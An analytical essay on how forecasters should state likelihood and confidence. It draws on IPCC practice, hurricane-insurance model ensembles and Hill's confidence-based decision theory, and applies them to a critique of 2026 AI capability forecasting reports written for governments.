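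Authors state confidence at one of five levels, from very low to very high, without percentages. They first judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then judge agreement as low, medium or high. Stronger evidence or greater agreement generally means more confidence, but no fixed rule assigns a level to each combination, and authors must describe how they reached theirs. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two judgements and assign no confidence level.

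IPCC authors should normally state a likelihood without a confidence level only if their confidence is high or very high. Readers can therefore infer from a "likely" with no confidence level that the authors also consider the evidence good.

On this scheme, the ten evenly spaced forecasts for the AI-run chemistry laboratory would count as high agreement with limited evidence. This label is useful because it shows the agreement without treating it as evidence. However, agreement raises confidence under the scheme even if the parties agree because they share data. Only the evidence scale accounts for independence, since Mastrandrea and colleagues call evidence most robust when it comes from several consistent, independent lines. An author who overlooks a common source can therefore overrate both agreement and evidence.

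Mastrandrea and colleagues also worried about agreement among a report's authors, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and their estimates tend to stay too close to earlier versions. In their guidance, they suggest that each author write down their own judgement before the discussion starts, which a team of AI forecasters could easily do too.

### From 90% to "likely"

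In its 2013 report, the IPCC applied the scales to an ensemble of climate models. For each emissions scenario, it took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the models' projections. If the models were a fair sample of the possibilities, the real outcome would have a 90% chance of falling in that range, which is "very likely" on the IPCC's scale. The *Summary for Policymakers* (2013) called the range only "likely", to account for additional uncertainties and different levels of confidence in the models.

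On a normal curve, the middle 90% extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre and the middle 66% extends 0.954. If the same range is to hold only 66% of the probability, the standard deviation has to grow by a factor of

1.645/0.954 = 1.72

The table shows what this does to the projections for 2081–2100, relative to 1986–2005.

| Emissions scenario | Models' 5–95% range, called "likely" | 90% range after the discount |
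|---|---|---|
| Low (RCP2.6) | 0.3 to 1.7 °C | −0.2 to 2.2 °C |
| Intermediate (RCP4.5) | 1.1 to 2.6 °C | 0.6 to 3.1 °C |
| High (RCP8.5) | 2.6 to 4.8 °C | 1.8 to 5.6 °C |

The IPCC did not publish the last column. "Likely" means at least 66%, so these are the widest ranges consistent with the wording. If the IPCC meant 80%, the factor would be 1.3. The normal curve is also an assumption, and the discount does not show whether the missing probability lies mostly above or below the range.

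The discount can also be expressed as a correlation, r, between the members' errors. In a large, unbiased ensemble of equally good members, the error of the average is √(r/(1 − r)) times the spread. A factor of 1.72 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75, and a factor of 1.3 to about 0.62. The IPCC reached its discount by expert judgement rather than this formula, but these correlations are close to those measured among COVID-19 models and language models.

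A forecaster of AI capabilities with no record of outcomes could start by applying the same discount, calling the central 90% of an ensemble "likely". That discount would be too small for an ensemble whose members share almost everything. For example, the twelve curves fitted to Claude Opus 4.6's results differed so little that modestly widening their range would not have covered the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

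### Models that ran hot

Climate sensitivity is the long-term warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Several of the newest models available for the 2021 report had sensitivities above 5 °C, higher than other evidence supported, and some of these also simulated more past warming than was observed. Because CMIP had come to include more related models, a plain average would have given these high-sensitivity models a large influence on the projections.

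The IPCC assessed climate sensitivity from several kinds of evidence instead of discounting the raw range again. The evidence included the physics of individual processes, the warming observed since the 19th century and the climates of the distant past. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) gives a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. The IPCC then combined the models' projections with this assessment and with observed warming, which gave less weight to models that had overestimated the rate of past warming.

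For the highest emissions scenario, this gave a best estimate of 4.4 °C of warming by 2081–2100 and a very likely range of 3.3 to 5.7 °C, relative to 1850–1900. GreenFacts' *Projected change in global mean surface air temperature* gives 0.61 °C of warming between the two reference periods. Adding this to the 2013 range for a similar scenario puts it on roughly the same baseline, at 3.2 to 5.4 °C. The two ranges are almost the same, but the 2013 one was called "likely" rather than "very likely".

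The added certainty came from evidence outside the ensemble, since the models disagreed more than before about climate sensitivity. For AI forecasts, that would mean checking a forecasting model against quantities it was not fitted to, such as how much AI has sped up a company's research, and reducing its weight if it gets them wrong.

### How readers take the words

Defined likelihood terms can still mislead readers who attach other numbers to the words. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers what probabilities were conveyed by sentences from the 2007 report. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They put "very likely" well below the intended 90% and "very unlikely" well above 10%. Their answers also varied with their political views and their beliefs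 about climate change.

Some volunteers could consult the IPCC's conversion table while they read, but this helped less than printing the numbers in the sentence, next to the words.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. The pull towards 50% appeared throughout, as did the benefit of adding the numbers. Part of the pull may be an artefact, because people who are unsure of an answer often choose something near the middle of the scale. That would not explain why the numbers helped, unless they also made readers more certain of the meaning, which would still be a reason to include them.

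A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% thinks the outcome has a 30% chance of not happening, at least three times the chance the IPCC meant. Such misreadings also add to the discount already applied to the models. A reader who gives the 2013 "likely" range a 55% chance of containing the outcome has in effect widened the models' standard deviation by a factor of 2.2 instead of 1.7.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. "Unlikely" could then suggest one probability for a mild winter and another for an AI system that helps to build a weapon. Framing can affect interpretation too, so the guidance suggests giving the probability of each outcome, such as a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving.

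Even experts do not keep confidence and likelihood fully apart. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines, who gave wider probability intervals for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Under the guidance, the level of confidence should not change the probability.

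Weak evidence is a good reason to be less sure, but readers who widen a range because confidence in it is only medium may count the same doubt twice. In its 2013 report, the IPCC had already lowered the likelihood of its temperature ranges from "very likely" to "likely", and it gave the mid-century range medium confidence. A reader who then widened the ranges could not tell whether the IPCC had already allowed for the same doubt. A forecaster can prevent this by adding a sentence such as "We lowered the chance from 90% to 66% because the models share errors."

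## Hurricane insurance: how much confidence a decision needs

A government that reads "likely, with medium confidence" has to decide what to do, but standard decision theory uses the likelihood and not the confidence. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2020) sets out a way to use both. Its example is hurricane insurance, which companies price using related models that disagree.

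### Thirteen models of one coastline

Insurers price most risks from past claims, but large hurricanes are too rare for that. The standard US database has about 300 storms that struck the Atlantic coast, and only a third were major hurricanes. UK rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to fail at most once in 200 years, but the usable record covers at most 120 years. Insurers therefore buy simulations from specialist companies. The simulations differ because scientists disagree about what affects how often hurricanes occur. A Florida commission used 972 models when it assessed the industry in 2007.

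Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a leading modelling company, has sold a five-year forecast of US hurricane landfalls since 2006. At first a panel of experts supplied the forecast. *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (Roussos, 2020) reports that experts chose weights for a set of statistical models from 2007 to 2011, and that RMS then weighted the models by past performance. By 2015 the forecast combined 13 models, according to RMS's *We're Still All Wondering Where Have All the Hurricanes Gone* (2015).

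Twelve of the 13 are combinations of a few choices:

- A direct model predicts landfalls from past landfalls. An indirect model predicts storms in the whole Atlantic and multiplies them by the share that reach the US coast.
- Each of these has a second version that adds sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans.
- Each of the resulting four has a "shift" variant, which includes a chance that the Atlantic will return to a quiet phase, and an "active baseline" variant, which does not.

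The thirteenth is the long-term average, which treats hurricane frequency as constant.

The shift and active-baseline models depend on incompatible explanations of the quiet 1970s and 1980s. The shift models treat those decades as part of a natural cycle that could turn quiet again. The active-baseline models attribute them to particles in the atmosphere, mainly from volcanoes, that had cooled the sea, so they assume no quiet phase to return to and forecast more landfalls. RMS (2017) reported that the shift models indicated a move to a less active phase, while the active-baseline and sea-temperature models did not. RMS (2018) expected forecasts from the latter two groups to stay above the long-term average in the next update. In *Uncertainty in Hurricane Frequency*, a presentation for RMS, Nielsen (2013) said the theories behind an earlier set of nine models "contradict each other", although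 all were reasonable and consistent with the data.

The choice of model affects insurance prices. When RMS introduced its five-year forecast, the modelled frequency of major US hurricane landfalls rose by more than 30% (Claims Journal, 2006). RMS's *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21* still included the long-term average alongside the forecast, so an insurer could choose between them.

### What insurers did with the average

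RMS gives its customers one weighted average of the 13 models. In 2013, according to Nielsen, it set the weights by having every model predict each five-year period from 1950 to 2010 without using data from that period. The best model for a period got a point, and the points became the weights. But 60 years contain only 12 non-overlapping five-year periods, so one or two lucky predictions could change the weights considerably. A different scoring rule could also change the average, and Roussos and colleagues know of companies in this market whose scoring rules support different results.

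The average also hides how far the models disagree. In *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a plainer account of the same work, the three philosophers recall that scientists at an insurance company who were dissatisfied with this approached them in 2016. Some insurers allowed for the hidden uncertainty by inflating the average probability, perhaps even doubling it, but they had no principled way to choose the factor.

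### Higher stakes, more confidence

The philosophers adapted a proposal by the decision theorist Brian Hill. His *Confidence and decision* (2013) starts from the maxim that the more important a decision is, the more confidence we should have in a belief before using it to make that decision.

In Hill's example, an urn holds a million balls. A governor knows that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red, and advisers estimate that no more than ten are red. The governor can accept or refuse each of two bets on the colour of one ball.

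| | Small bet | Large bet |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ball | Win $10,000 | Win $10 million |
| Red ball | Lose $1 million | Lose $1 billion |
| Average result with 10 red balls | +$9,990 | +$9.99 million |
| Average result with 10,000 red balls | −$100 | −$100,000 |

The large bet is the small one multiplied by 1,000. Someone who values every dollar equally and uses the same probability for both bets must therefore accept both or refuse both. The same is true of someone who always assumes the worst case in one fixed range. Hill finds it reasonable to accept the small bet and refuse the large one, because the governor may trust the advisers' estimate enough to risk a million dollars on it but not a billion.

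The confidence approach turns this into a procedure with three steps:

1. The decision-maker, or an adviser, states several ranges for the probability, each inside the next, and judges how much confidence the evidence supports in each. Nobody can consistently be more confident in a narrow range than in a wider one that contains it.
2. The decision-maker judges how much is at stake and applies a rule, fixed beforehand, that links higher stakes to a higher level of confidence. This selects one range.
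3. The decision-maker applies a decision rule designed for ranges. The usual example is maximin expected utility, a worst-case rule. It calculates the expected result of each option at every probability in the range, notes the worst, and picks the option whose worst expected result is best.

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, credits Gärdenfors and Sahlin with the first representation of this kind, in 1982. Their representation lacked a formal rule connecting the level of confidence to the decision.

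### From ten models to a price

Roussos and colleagues demonstrate the procedure with ten invented models, not with RMS's own figures. The models put the chance that a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year at between 0.61% and 0.92%. An insurer wants to sell one contract that pays $100,000 if this happens. It must hold the full $100,000 in reserve, at an annual cost of 5%, so

minimum price = $5,000 + probability × $100,000

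The insurer starts with the model that scored best on past data, which gives 0.70%. It then adds the next best model, widens the range to include that model's result, and repeats until all ten are included. Ranges that cover one to four models get low confidence, five to eight get medium, and nine or ten get high. Within each level the insurer uses the narrowest range, since it has decided that differences in confidence within a level don't matter.

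This contract would be the insurer's whole business, but no lives depend on it, so the insurer puts the stakes at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its rule requires low confidence for stakes below 0.6, medium confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, and high confidence above 0.9. The contract therefore needs medium confidence, which corresponds to the range from 0.68% to 0.76%. The worst case for an insurer is the highest probability, so it uses 0.76%.

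| Method | Probability used | Price of one contract | Price of each of 20 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence (0.70%) | 0.70% | $5,700 | $950 |
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 | $970 |
| Medium confidence (0.68–0.76%) | 0.76% | $5,760 | $1,010 |
| High confidence (0.61–0.91%) | 0.91% | $5,910 | $1,160 |
| Weighted average, doubled | 1.44% | $6,440 | $1,690 |

In the last column, 20 contracts share the cost of one $100,000 reserve. Sharing the reserve makes the differences between methods clearer, but it would be reckless if one hurricane could trigger all 20 contracts.

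At medium confidence, the price is slightly above the one based on the average and about a tenth below the one based on the doubled average. Roussos and colleagues conclude that doubling is baseless and expensive, which is fair only if the true probability lies within the models' range. The doubled figure of 1.44% is higher than all ten results, but the true probability could be too if the models share a large error. An insurer who doubles the average may be crudely allowing for such an error, which even the high-confidence range in the table doesn't cover because it reflects only the models' disagreement.

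### When the models are related

Roussos and colleagues offer several ways to build the ranges, depending on what is known about the models. If one model is clearly best and the others can be ranked reliably, the user adds them in order of skill, as above. If the ranking is unreliable, as it probably is for hurricane models, the user adds the models closest to the best one first. If no model stands out, the user can take the central 50%, 80% and so on of a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the models.

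The last method is the most vulnerable to related models. A copy of an existing model moves the mean without adding information, and a copy that lies near the mean also narrows the spread. Adding models by distance is safer, because an exact copy does not change the range. But a copy can still inflate confidence if the user assigns it by counting models. Suppose the first five of the ten are versions of one model and the rest are unrelated. The five models supporting the medium-confidence range then count as one family. If the insurer required three families for medium confidence, it would have to include the sixth and seventh models. The range would widen to 0.61–0.83%, and the price would rise from $5,760 to $5,830.

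Counting model families does not help with an error that every family shares. Roussos notes that the hurricane models insurers used at the time were built from the historical record and did not account for climate change. If warming changes how hurricanes form, all 13 models could be wrong in the same direction.

For such cases, the philosophers describe a view of climate models held by the climate scientist David Stainforth and others. On this view, the models are so interdependent that their agreement adds no confidence, and their full range shows only the minimum uncertainty a user should assume. Even the models' widest range would then get low confidence. A decision that requires high confidence would need a wider range than the models support, in the extreme from 0 to 100%, and the approach gives little guidance on how much wider.

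A measured error correlation would provide some of that guidance, and so would a discount like the one the IPCC applied when it called its models' 90% range only "likely". Roussos and colleagues would rather state likelihood and confidence separately, calling the same range "very likely" with medium confidence and "likely" with high confidence. A decision-maker could then choose the version that suits the stakes.

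### An AI capability and two decisions

Suppose a government uses the same procedure to forecast whether, within a year, criminals will have AI systems that can break into hospital networks without expert help. Its advisers' best estimate is 35%. They put the chance at 30–40% with low confidence, 15–60% with medium confidence and 5–85% with high confidence.

The government is considering two precautions. Staff training costs 1 and would avert a loss of 10 from disrupted billing. New software costs 50 and would avert a loss of 100 from disrupted treatment. All the amounts are in millions, and each precaution is assumed to work perfectly. Under the worst-case rule, a precaution passes if

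cost < highest probability in the range × loss averted

| Probability used | Expected loss without training | Cost of training | Expected loss without new software | Cost of new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, 35% | 3.5 | 1 | 35 | 50 |
| Low confidence, worst case 40% | 4 | 1 | 40 | 50 |
| Medium confidence, worst case 60% | 6 | 1 | 60 | 50 |
| High confidence, worst case 85% | 8.5 | 1 | 85 | 50 |

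Little is at stake in the training decision, so low confidence is enough. Training passes even at the bottom of the low-confidence range, where the expected loss is 3. The software fails at the best estimate and on the low-confidence range, but passes on the other two ranges. If the government demands high confidence when a loss of 100 is possible, it should buy the software.

Demanding more confidence makes the government readier to act because the case against the software depends on the chance being below 50%. The advisers have only low confidence that it is, and the government won't risk hospital treatment on that belief.

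### When the precaution can do harm

So far, acting has had a known cost, so considering the worst case has always favored acting. But many precautions against AI risks have uncertain side effects. Suppose replacing the software could disrupt treatment, causing an additional loss of 100. The advisers' best estimate of the chance of disruption is 5%, with ranges of 4–6% at low confidence, 2–20% at medium and 1–40% at high.

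| Range used | Worst expected loss without new software | Worst expected loss with new software | Choice under the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 40 | 50 + 6 = 56 | Keep the old software |
| Medium confidence | 60 | 50 + 20 = 70 | Keep the old software |
| High confidence | 85 | 50 + 40 = 90 | Keep the old software |

Under the worst-case rule, the government should now reject the software at every level. But if the advisers could lower the top of their high-confidence range for the side effect from 40% to 30%, the total with new software would be 80, and the government should buy it. So research into the precaution could matter as much as a better forecast of the capability.

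The worst-case rule also evaluates each option using different probabilities. It uses an 85% chance of the capability for keeping the old software, and a 40% chance of a failed replacement for buying the new software. Under an alternative, the unanimity rule, one option is preferable only if it does better at every combination of probabilities in the selected ranges. Neither option does so on the high-confidence ranges, because new software is better if the capability is likely and the replacement is safe, but worse if the capability is unlikely and the replacement is risky.

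*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) develops a theory in which preferences are indeterminate when confidence in the relevant beliefs does not match the stakes. A government with indeterminate preferences could look for a cheaper option. A safe precaution that averted the same loss of 100 for less than 5 would be worth its cost at every probability in the high-confidence range.

### Against expected value on an average

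The standard alternative is to average the forecasts and choose the option with the best expected value. With a probability of 35%, that means buying the training but not the software, even if the software has no side effects. A good practical argument for using expected value is that it does better over many decisions if the probabilities are right. In 100 separate decisions like the one about the software, buying it every time would cost 5,000. Never buying it would cost about 3,500 if the capability arrived in 35% of cases.

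That argument is weaker when all the probabilities come from one ensemble, because an error shared by its members does not average out over many decisions. If there is such an error and the true figure is 70%, never buying the software costs about 7,000.

A defender of expected value can include this possibility in the calculation. If the government gives an 80% chance that 35% is right and a 20% chance that 70% is right, it should use

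0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 70% = 42%

and still not buy the software. It could also count a run of losses that bankrupts the hospitals as worse than the sum of its parts. This is a better method than using the raw average, and a government that can defend the 80% and the 20% has little reason to prefer a worst-case rule. The confidence approach is useful when nobody can defend such weights. Roussos considers averages a reliable guide only when uncertainty is small, data are plentiful and different scoring rules give similar results.

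An old theoretical argument for using a single probability also holds that anyone who does otherwise can be sold a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. Hill replies that this assumes people will buy and sell a bet at the same price, and at the same odds however much is at stake. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. A cautious person might pay at most $100,000 for a ticket worth $1 million if a black ball is drawn, and sell such a ticket for no less than $800,000. Nobody can use the gap between those prices to guarantee that this person loses money.

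Sequences of decisions are harder to handle, because rules that depart from expected utility can lead people to make inconsistent choices over time. Hill points to proposed answers but mainly replies that expected utility's trouble with weak evidence is the more serious fault. That seems right for a single large decision about AI, but an agency that revises its policy every few months should take the objection more seriously.

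### Who sets the ordering and the stakes?

The approach requires three judgements that an average seems to avoid, so the result may depend on who makes them. Hill has experts supply the ranges and their order, which are matters of belief, and policymakers decide how much confidence to demand, which is a matter of values. A worst-case rule with one fixed range mixes belief with values. If an adviser reports 25–75%, nobody can tell whether the evidence supports that range or the adviser is less cautious than a colleague who reports 0–100%.

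Roussos and colleagues propose that, in an insurance company, the science department should supply the ranges, senior managers should define the stakes, and the shareholders' appetite for uncertainty should determine how much confidence to require. For public policy, they suggest considering political debate as well as the attitude of one official. They add that averaging also involves value judgements, which are hidden in the choice of scoring rule.

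The division is less clear in practice, because someone has to decide where medium confidence ends and high confidence begins. In the insurance example, high confidence at first required eight models. The modellers doubted the eighth, which had been built for another region, so the insurer raised the requirement to nine. This increased the high-confidence price from $5,860 to $5,910. The reason was scientific, but an adviser who wanted a particular outcome could move a boundary in the same way. Roussos therefore wants organisations to set rules for what counts as enough evidence, so that different people can apply them consistently. They should do this before anyone knows which decision the levels will affect.

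### Does the worst case dominate?

A worst-case rule uses only the least favourable end of a range. In the insurance example, the price depends on the fifth-best model, which had only 11.5% of the weight in the average. Roussos replies that the insurer can use the rule to set a price without endorsing that model's probability as the best one. At low stakes, the insurer would use the best model alone. If the average has a better record than any single model, the insurer can build its ranges around the average instead.

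Hill answers the charge of excessive caution similarly. A worst-case rule with a fixed range applies the same caution to $1 as to $1 billion, whereas the confidence approach uses narrower ranges when less is at stake. A decision-maker can also require only medium confidence across a wide span of stakes, or choose a less pessimistic rule.

One such rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. On the high-confidence range, with no side effects, the government would buy the software only if it gave the worst case a weight of more than 56%. Officials can therefore express caution through the decision rule as well as through the level of confidence. Roussos admits not knowing how to convert one into the other, so two officials could agree on how cautious to be and still reach different decisions.

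These replies work well for small and moderate stakes, but less well for possible AI catastrophes, where the stakes are highest and the evidence is often poorest. If we can be highly confident only in a range of 0 to 100%, the worst-case rule justifies any safe and effective precaution that costs less than the loss it averts, however unlikely that loss is. The forecast then has no effect on the decision, which depends only on the size of the loss and the precaution's cost and side effects.

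## AI capability forecasts written for governments

A government can demand more confidence for bigger decisions only if its advisers report both how likely an outcome is and how good the evidence behind that estimate is. Two 2026 reports explain to officials what AI may be able to do in the coming years. One is from RAND, a US policy research organisation, and the other is from an international team whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations. Both discuss uncertainty at length, but neither consistently gives a likelihood together with a level of confidence.

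### Three methods that moved together

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It compares surveys of AI researchers, prediction platforms such as Metaculus, and compute-based models, which estimate how much computing power AGI needs and when developers will have it. Forecasts from all three have moved towards earlier dates.

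| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: machines that outperform people at every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| Researchers: full automation of labour | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
| Metaculus: AGI as the platform defines it | About 2070 (2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| Cotra's compute-based model: AI that transforms the economy | About 2050 (2020) | About 2040 (2022) |

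Sarma and colleagues conclude that the consistency of this shift across independent methods "strengthens the signal". But they also write that compute-based forecasting has few independent models and modellers, and that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can cause correlated errors. They warn that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest forecasts, so the forecasts and the investment reinforce each other.

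These statements don't strictly contradict one another. A survey of thousands of researchers is a different method from a compute-based model, even if only a few people build such models. But the same news can still affect the results of different methods. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and forecasts on prediction platforms often change quickly after a major AI model comes out. Cotra's forecast moved to an earlier date because computing power and algorithms had improved faster than the model assumed, and the same progress produced the AI models that impressed the other forecasters.

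Suppose a reader starts with even odds that AGI is closer than people used to think, and that each of three forecasting methods would move to earlier dates 80% of the time if this were true and 40% of the time if it were false. If all three moved earlier independently, the odds would rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. If they all merely reacted to the same news, the odds would rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%, which is 22 percentage points lower.

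Sarma and colleagues rate several signals as high, medium or low for consistency and independence. They give capital investment a high rating, which seems to conflict with their warning that investment and company forecasts do not independently confirm each other.

They also treat the narrower range of estimates as a good sign. But forecasts also converge when their errors become more strongly correlated. In a later chapter they recognise this possibility and call for more varied models to find out whether the apparent convergence reflects "genuine signal or shared blind spots". This more defensible position belongs in the summary that officials are most likely to read.

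Forecasts from the different methods have generally moved earlier, but they still disagree widely on the date. Their latest medians run from 2033 to 2116, partly because they forecast different things. In the 2023 survey alone, the medians for two descriptions of very advanced AI were 69 years apart. An official can conclude that informed people now expect advanced AI sooner than they did in 2020, but not that several methods have converged on the 2030s.

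### Scenarios, triggers and conditional forecasts

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to plan for, rather than planning around a single date. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. An AI scenario likewise deserves a plan if it is plausible, would have serious consequences and the government is unprepared for it. Some preparations, such as hiring technical staff and building the capacity to test AI systems, are useful in almost every scenario. Others depend on timing. Strict near-term safety requirements, for example, assume that AGI is close.

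This is good advice for cheap preparations. But when money is short, officials have to choose which plausible scenarios to prepare for, and they need at least rough probabilities to do that. Dates matter too. The paper says that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 makes little operational difference, but it also says that research programmes take years to mature. A three-year programme that starts in 2026 would finish in time for AGI in 2030 but not in 2027.

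They recommend setting triggers in advance for reassessing plans, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically, because AI systems have already passed many striking milestones whose importance people disputed at the time. A trigger should therefore start a review without fixing the response in advance.

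Both triggers would be hard to measure. The METR tasks behind many forecasts took people at most 30 hours, so an AI model could have passed all of them without showing that it could handle work that takes people several weeks. AI companies own the best data on the automation of research and can withhold it, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. An agency that adopts these triggers should decide beforehand who will measure them, what access the measurers will have, and how large an error it will tolerate.

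The right trigger also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to take effect when a dangerous capability first exists, even if only inside a company. A government can wait for changes in jobs and wages before acting on labour policy, if it has already built the retraining and unemployment schemes it would need.

Their third recommendation is to ask conditional questions. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. Forecasters could instead estimate how different levels of investment or different international agreements would change the date a capability arrives.

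Conditional forecasts need careful wording, because a condition can be evidence about the outcome as well as a cause of it. Suppose forecasters expect governments to restrict AI development only if progress becomes alarmingly fast. They may then give a higher chance of AGI by 2030 in a world with restrictions than in one without, even if they think restrictions slow progress. An official deciding whether to impose a restriction needs to compare forecasts with and without it, keeping everything before the decision the same.

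### A report drafted by language models

Three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5, did most of the drafting for Sarma and colleagues. The lead researcher supplied outlines and direction, and the models wrote syntheses drawing on their training data. The human team then checked facts and citations, added recent publications and put the drafts through dozens of rounds of revision.

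The team found invented references, wrong publication years, outdated facts and claims stated more confidently than in the sources. Overconfident claims matter most in a report about uncertainty. They saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but said they stayed alert to blind spots the models might share.

Spiro's finding that three language models were worth only about 1.2 independent ones suggests that concern about related models was justified. Comparing drafts from three models would therefore catch one model's mistake more reliably than a misconception they all share.

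Human checkers are more likely to catch an invented citation than a missing argument. A researcher who looks up the citation will discover that it doesn't exist, but nothing in the drafts will point to an argument that all three models left out. Models trained on public text are likely to know the most discussed forecasts best, which are also the ones whose authors already read one another. The team relied mainly on its own expertise and outside reviewers to catch missing arguments. Someone could also list the main arguments before seeing any draft.

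### How the International AI Safety Report words its uncertainty

Governments began the other series of reports after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers evidence published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations. It presents four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

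| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable and need substantial help |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants with limited ability to learn new skills |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that might take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and work towards broad goals on their own |

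The report calls all four scenarios plausible but gives none of them a probability, because there is "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. But a reader who has to make a decision will weight them anyway, perhaps without noticing. If the weights are equal, the chance of AI that can do month-long tasks is 50%, the sum of the last two rows. If they are 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, it is 70%. Even though experts disagree, each could assign a probability to every scenario, and the report could print the full range.

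Events have also changed the weights since February. In the first scenario, rapid gains end after 2025, but METR measured further large gains during 2026. A plateau could still begin later in the decade.

In their section on capabilities by 2030, Bengio and colleagues use words such as "plausible", "likely" and "expected" without giving their probability ranges. Many of their forecasts are conditional on a trend. They write that if the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time keeps doubling every seven months, AI systems could complete tasks lasting several days by 2030. The sentence is correct, but it doesn't include a probability that the trend will hold.

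The missing probability matters a great deal because the forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. If the time horizon starts at 30 minutes at the end of 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 58 hours, or seven working days, by the end of 2029. With Moss's estimate of 4.3 months, it reaches about 1,150 hours, or seven working months.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The start of the section says the computing power used to train the largest AI models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but a later passage puts the growth at roughly 3,000-fold. Both match growth of fivefold a year, the first over three years and the second over five. Algorithms are also estimated to become two to six times more efficient each year. Over four years, that range compounds to between 16-fold and about 1,300-fold, yet the upper-end estimate for 2030 is only 10- to 100-fold. An official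 who copied one of these numbers into a briefing would not see how uncertain it was.

### How it shows disagreement

The paper shows disagreement well where it has numbers from different groups. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on other questions. Printing both figures is much better than averaging them to 14%, because it shows readers that the estimate depends on which group is asked.

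The study also included a conditional forecast of the kind RAND recommends. Estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues don't say whose estimates these were, but they were most likely the superforecasters', since the other group had already started at 20%.

An official would also want to know how likely the condition is. If one forecaster held both views, 18% of the condition's probability would have to fit within the 8%, so the condition could have a probability of at most 8/18, or 44%. It would be that high only if such rapid progress were impossible unless the condition were met. Publishing the condition's probability would let readers check whether the forecasts are consistent and know how often to expect the warning.

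Elsewhere the authors describe expert agreement without numbers. They list problems that require novel insight in mathematics and science among the tasks that most experts agree AI cannot do. They also report that AI models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, so the limits of what AI could do were already changing. The list may have accurately described expert opinion in 2025, but "most experts agree" did not tell readers how probable the judgement was or how soon it might become outdated.

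An official who reads both reports does not get two independent views, because both rely on METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's figures for computing power and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Sarma and colleagues also cite the Safety Report. If progress on METR's tasks is faster than progress on ordinary work, both reports will be wrong in the same direction.

### The intelligence agencies' rule

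US intelligence agencies have a stricter standard for wording. Intelligence Community Directive 203, usually called ICD 203, defines seven levels of likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgement, considering the quantity and quality of their sources and their understanding of the topic. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", because a hurried reader might remember only "high" or only "unlikely".

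The pilot forecast could follow this standard. For example:

*AI is very unlikely to make six years' worth of progress in two (8% according to superforecasters, 20% according to experts in AI forecasting). Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it relies on one pilot study in which the two groups disagreed.*

The example also shows why the numbers should stay. On the ICD 203 scale, 8% and 20% both count as "very unlikely", so the words alone would hide that one is two and a half times the other. The IPCC would call the first "very unlikely" and the second only "unlikely". The two scales also differ on "likely", which starts at 55% for an intelligence analyst and at 66% for a climate scientist. Bengio and colleagues write for both kinds of reader, and if they leave "likely" undefined, each may apply the scale they already know.

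An analyst who states confidence in a separate sentence can still get the level wrong, for example by counting ten reports that all depend on METR as ten good sources and stating high confidence. Intelligence agencies call this circular reporting, in which one claim returns through several channels and appears to confirm itself. An AI forecast should therefore list the original measurements as well as the reports that cite them.

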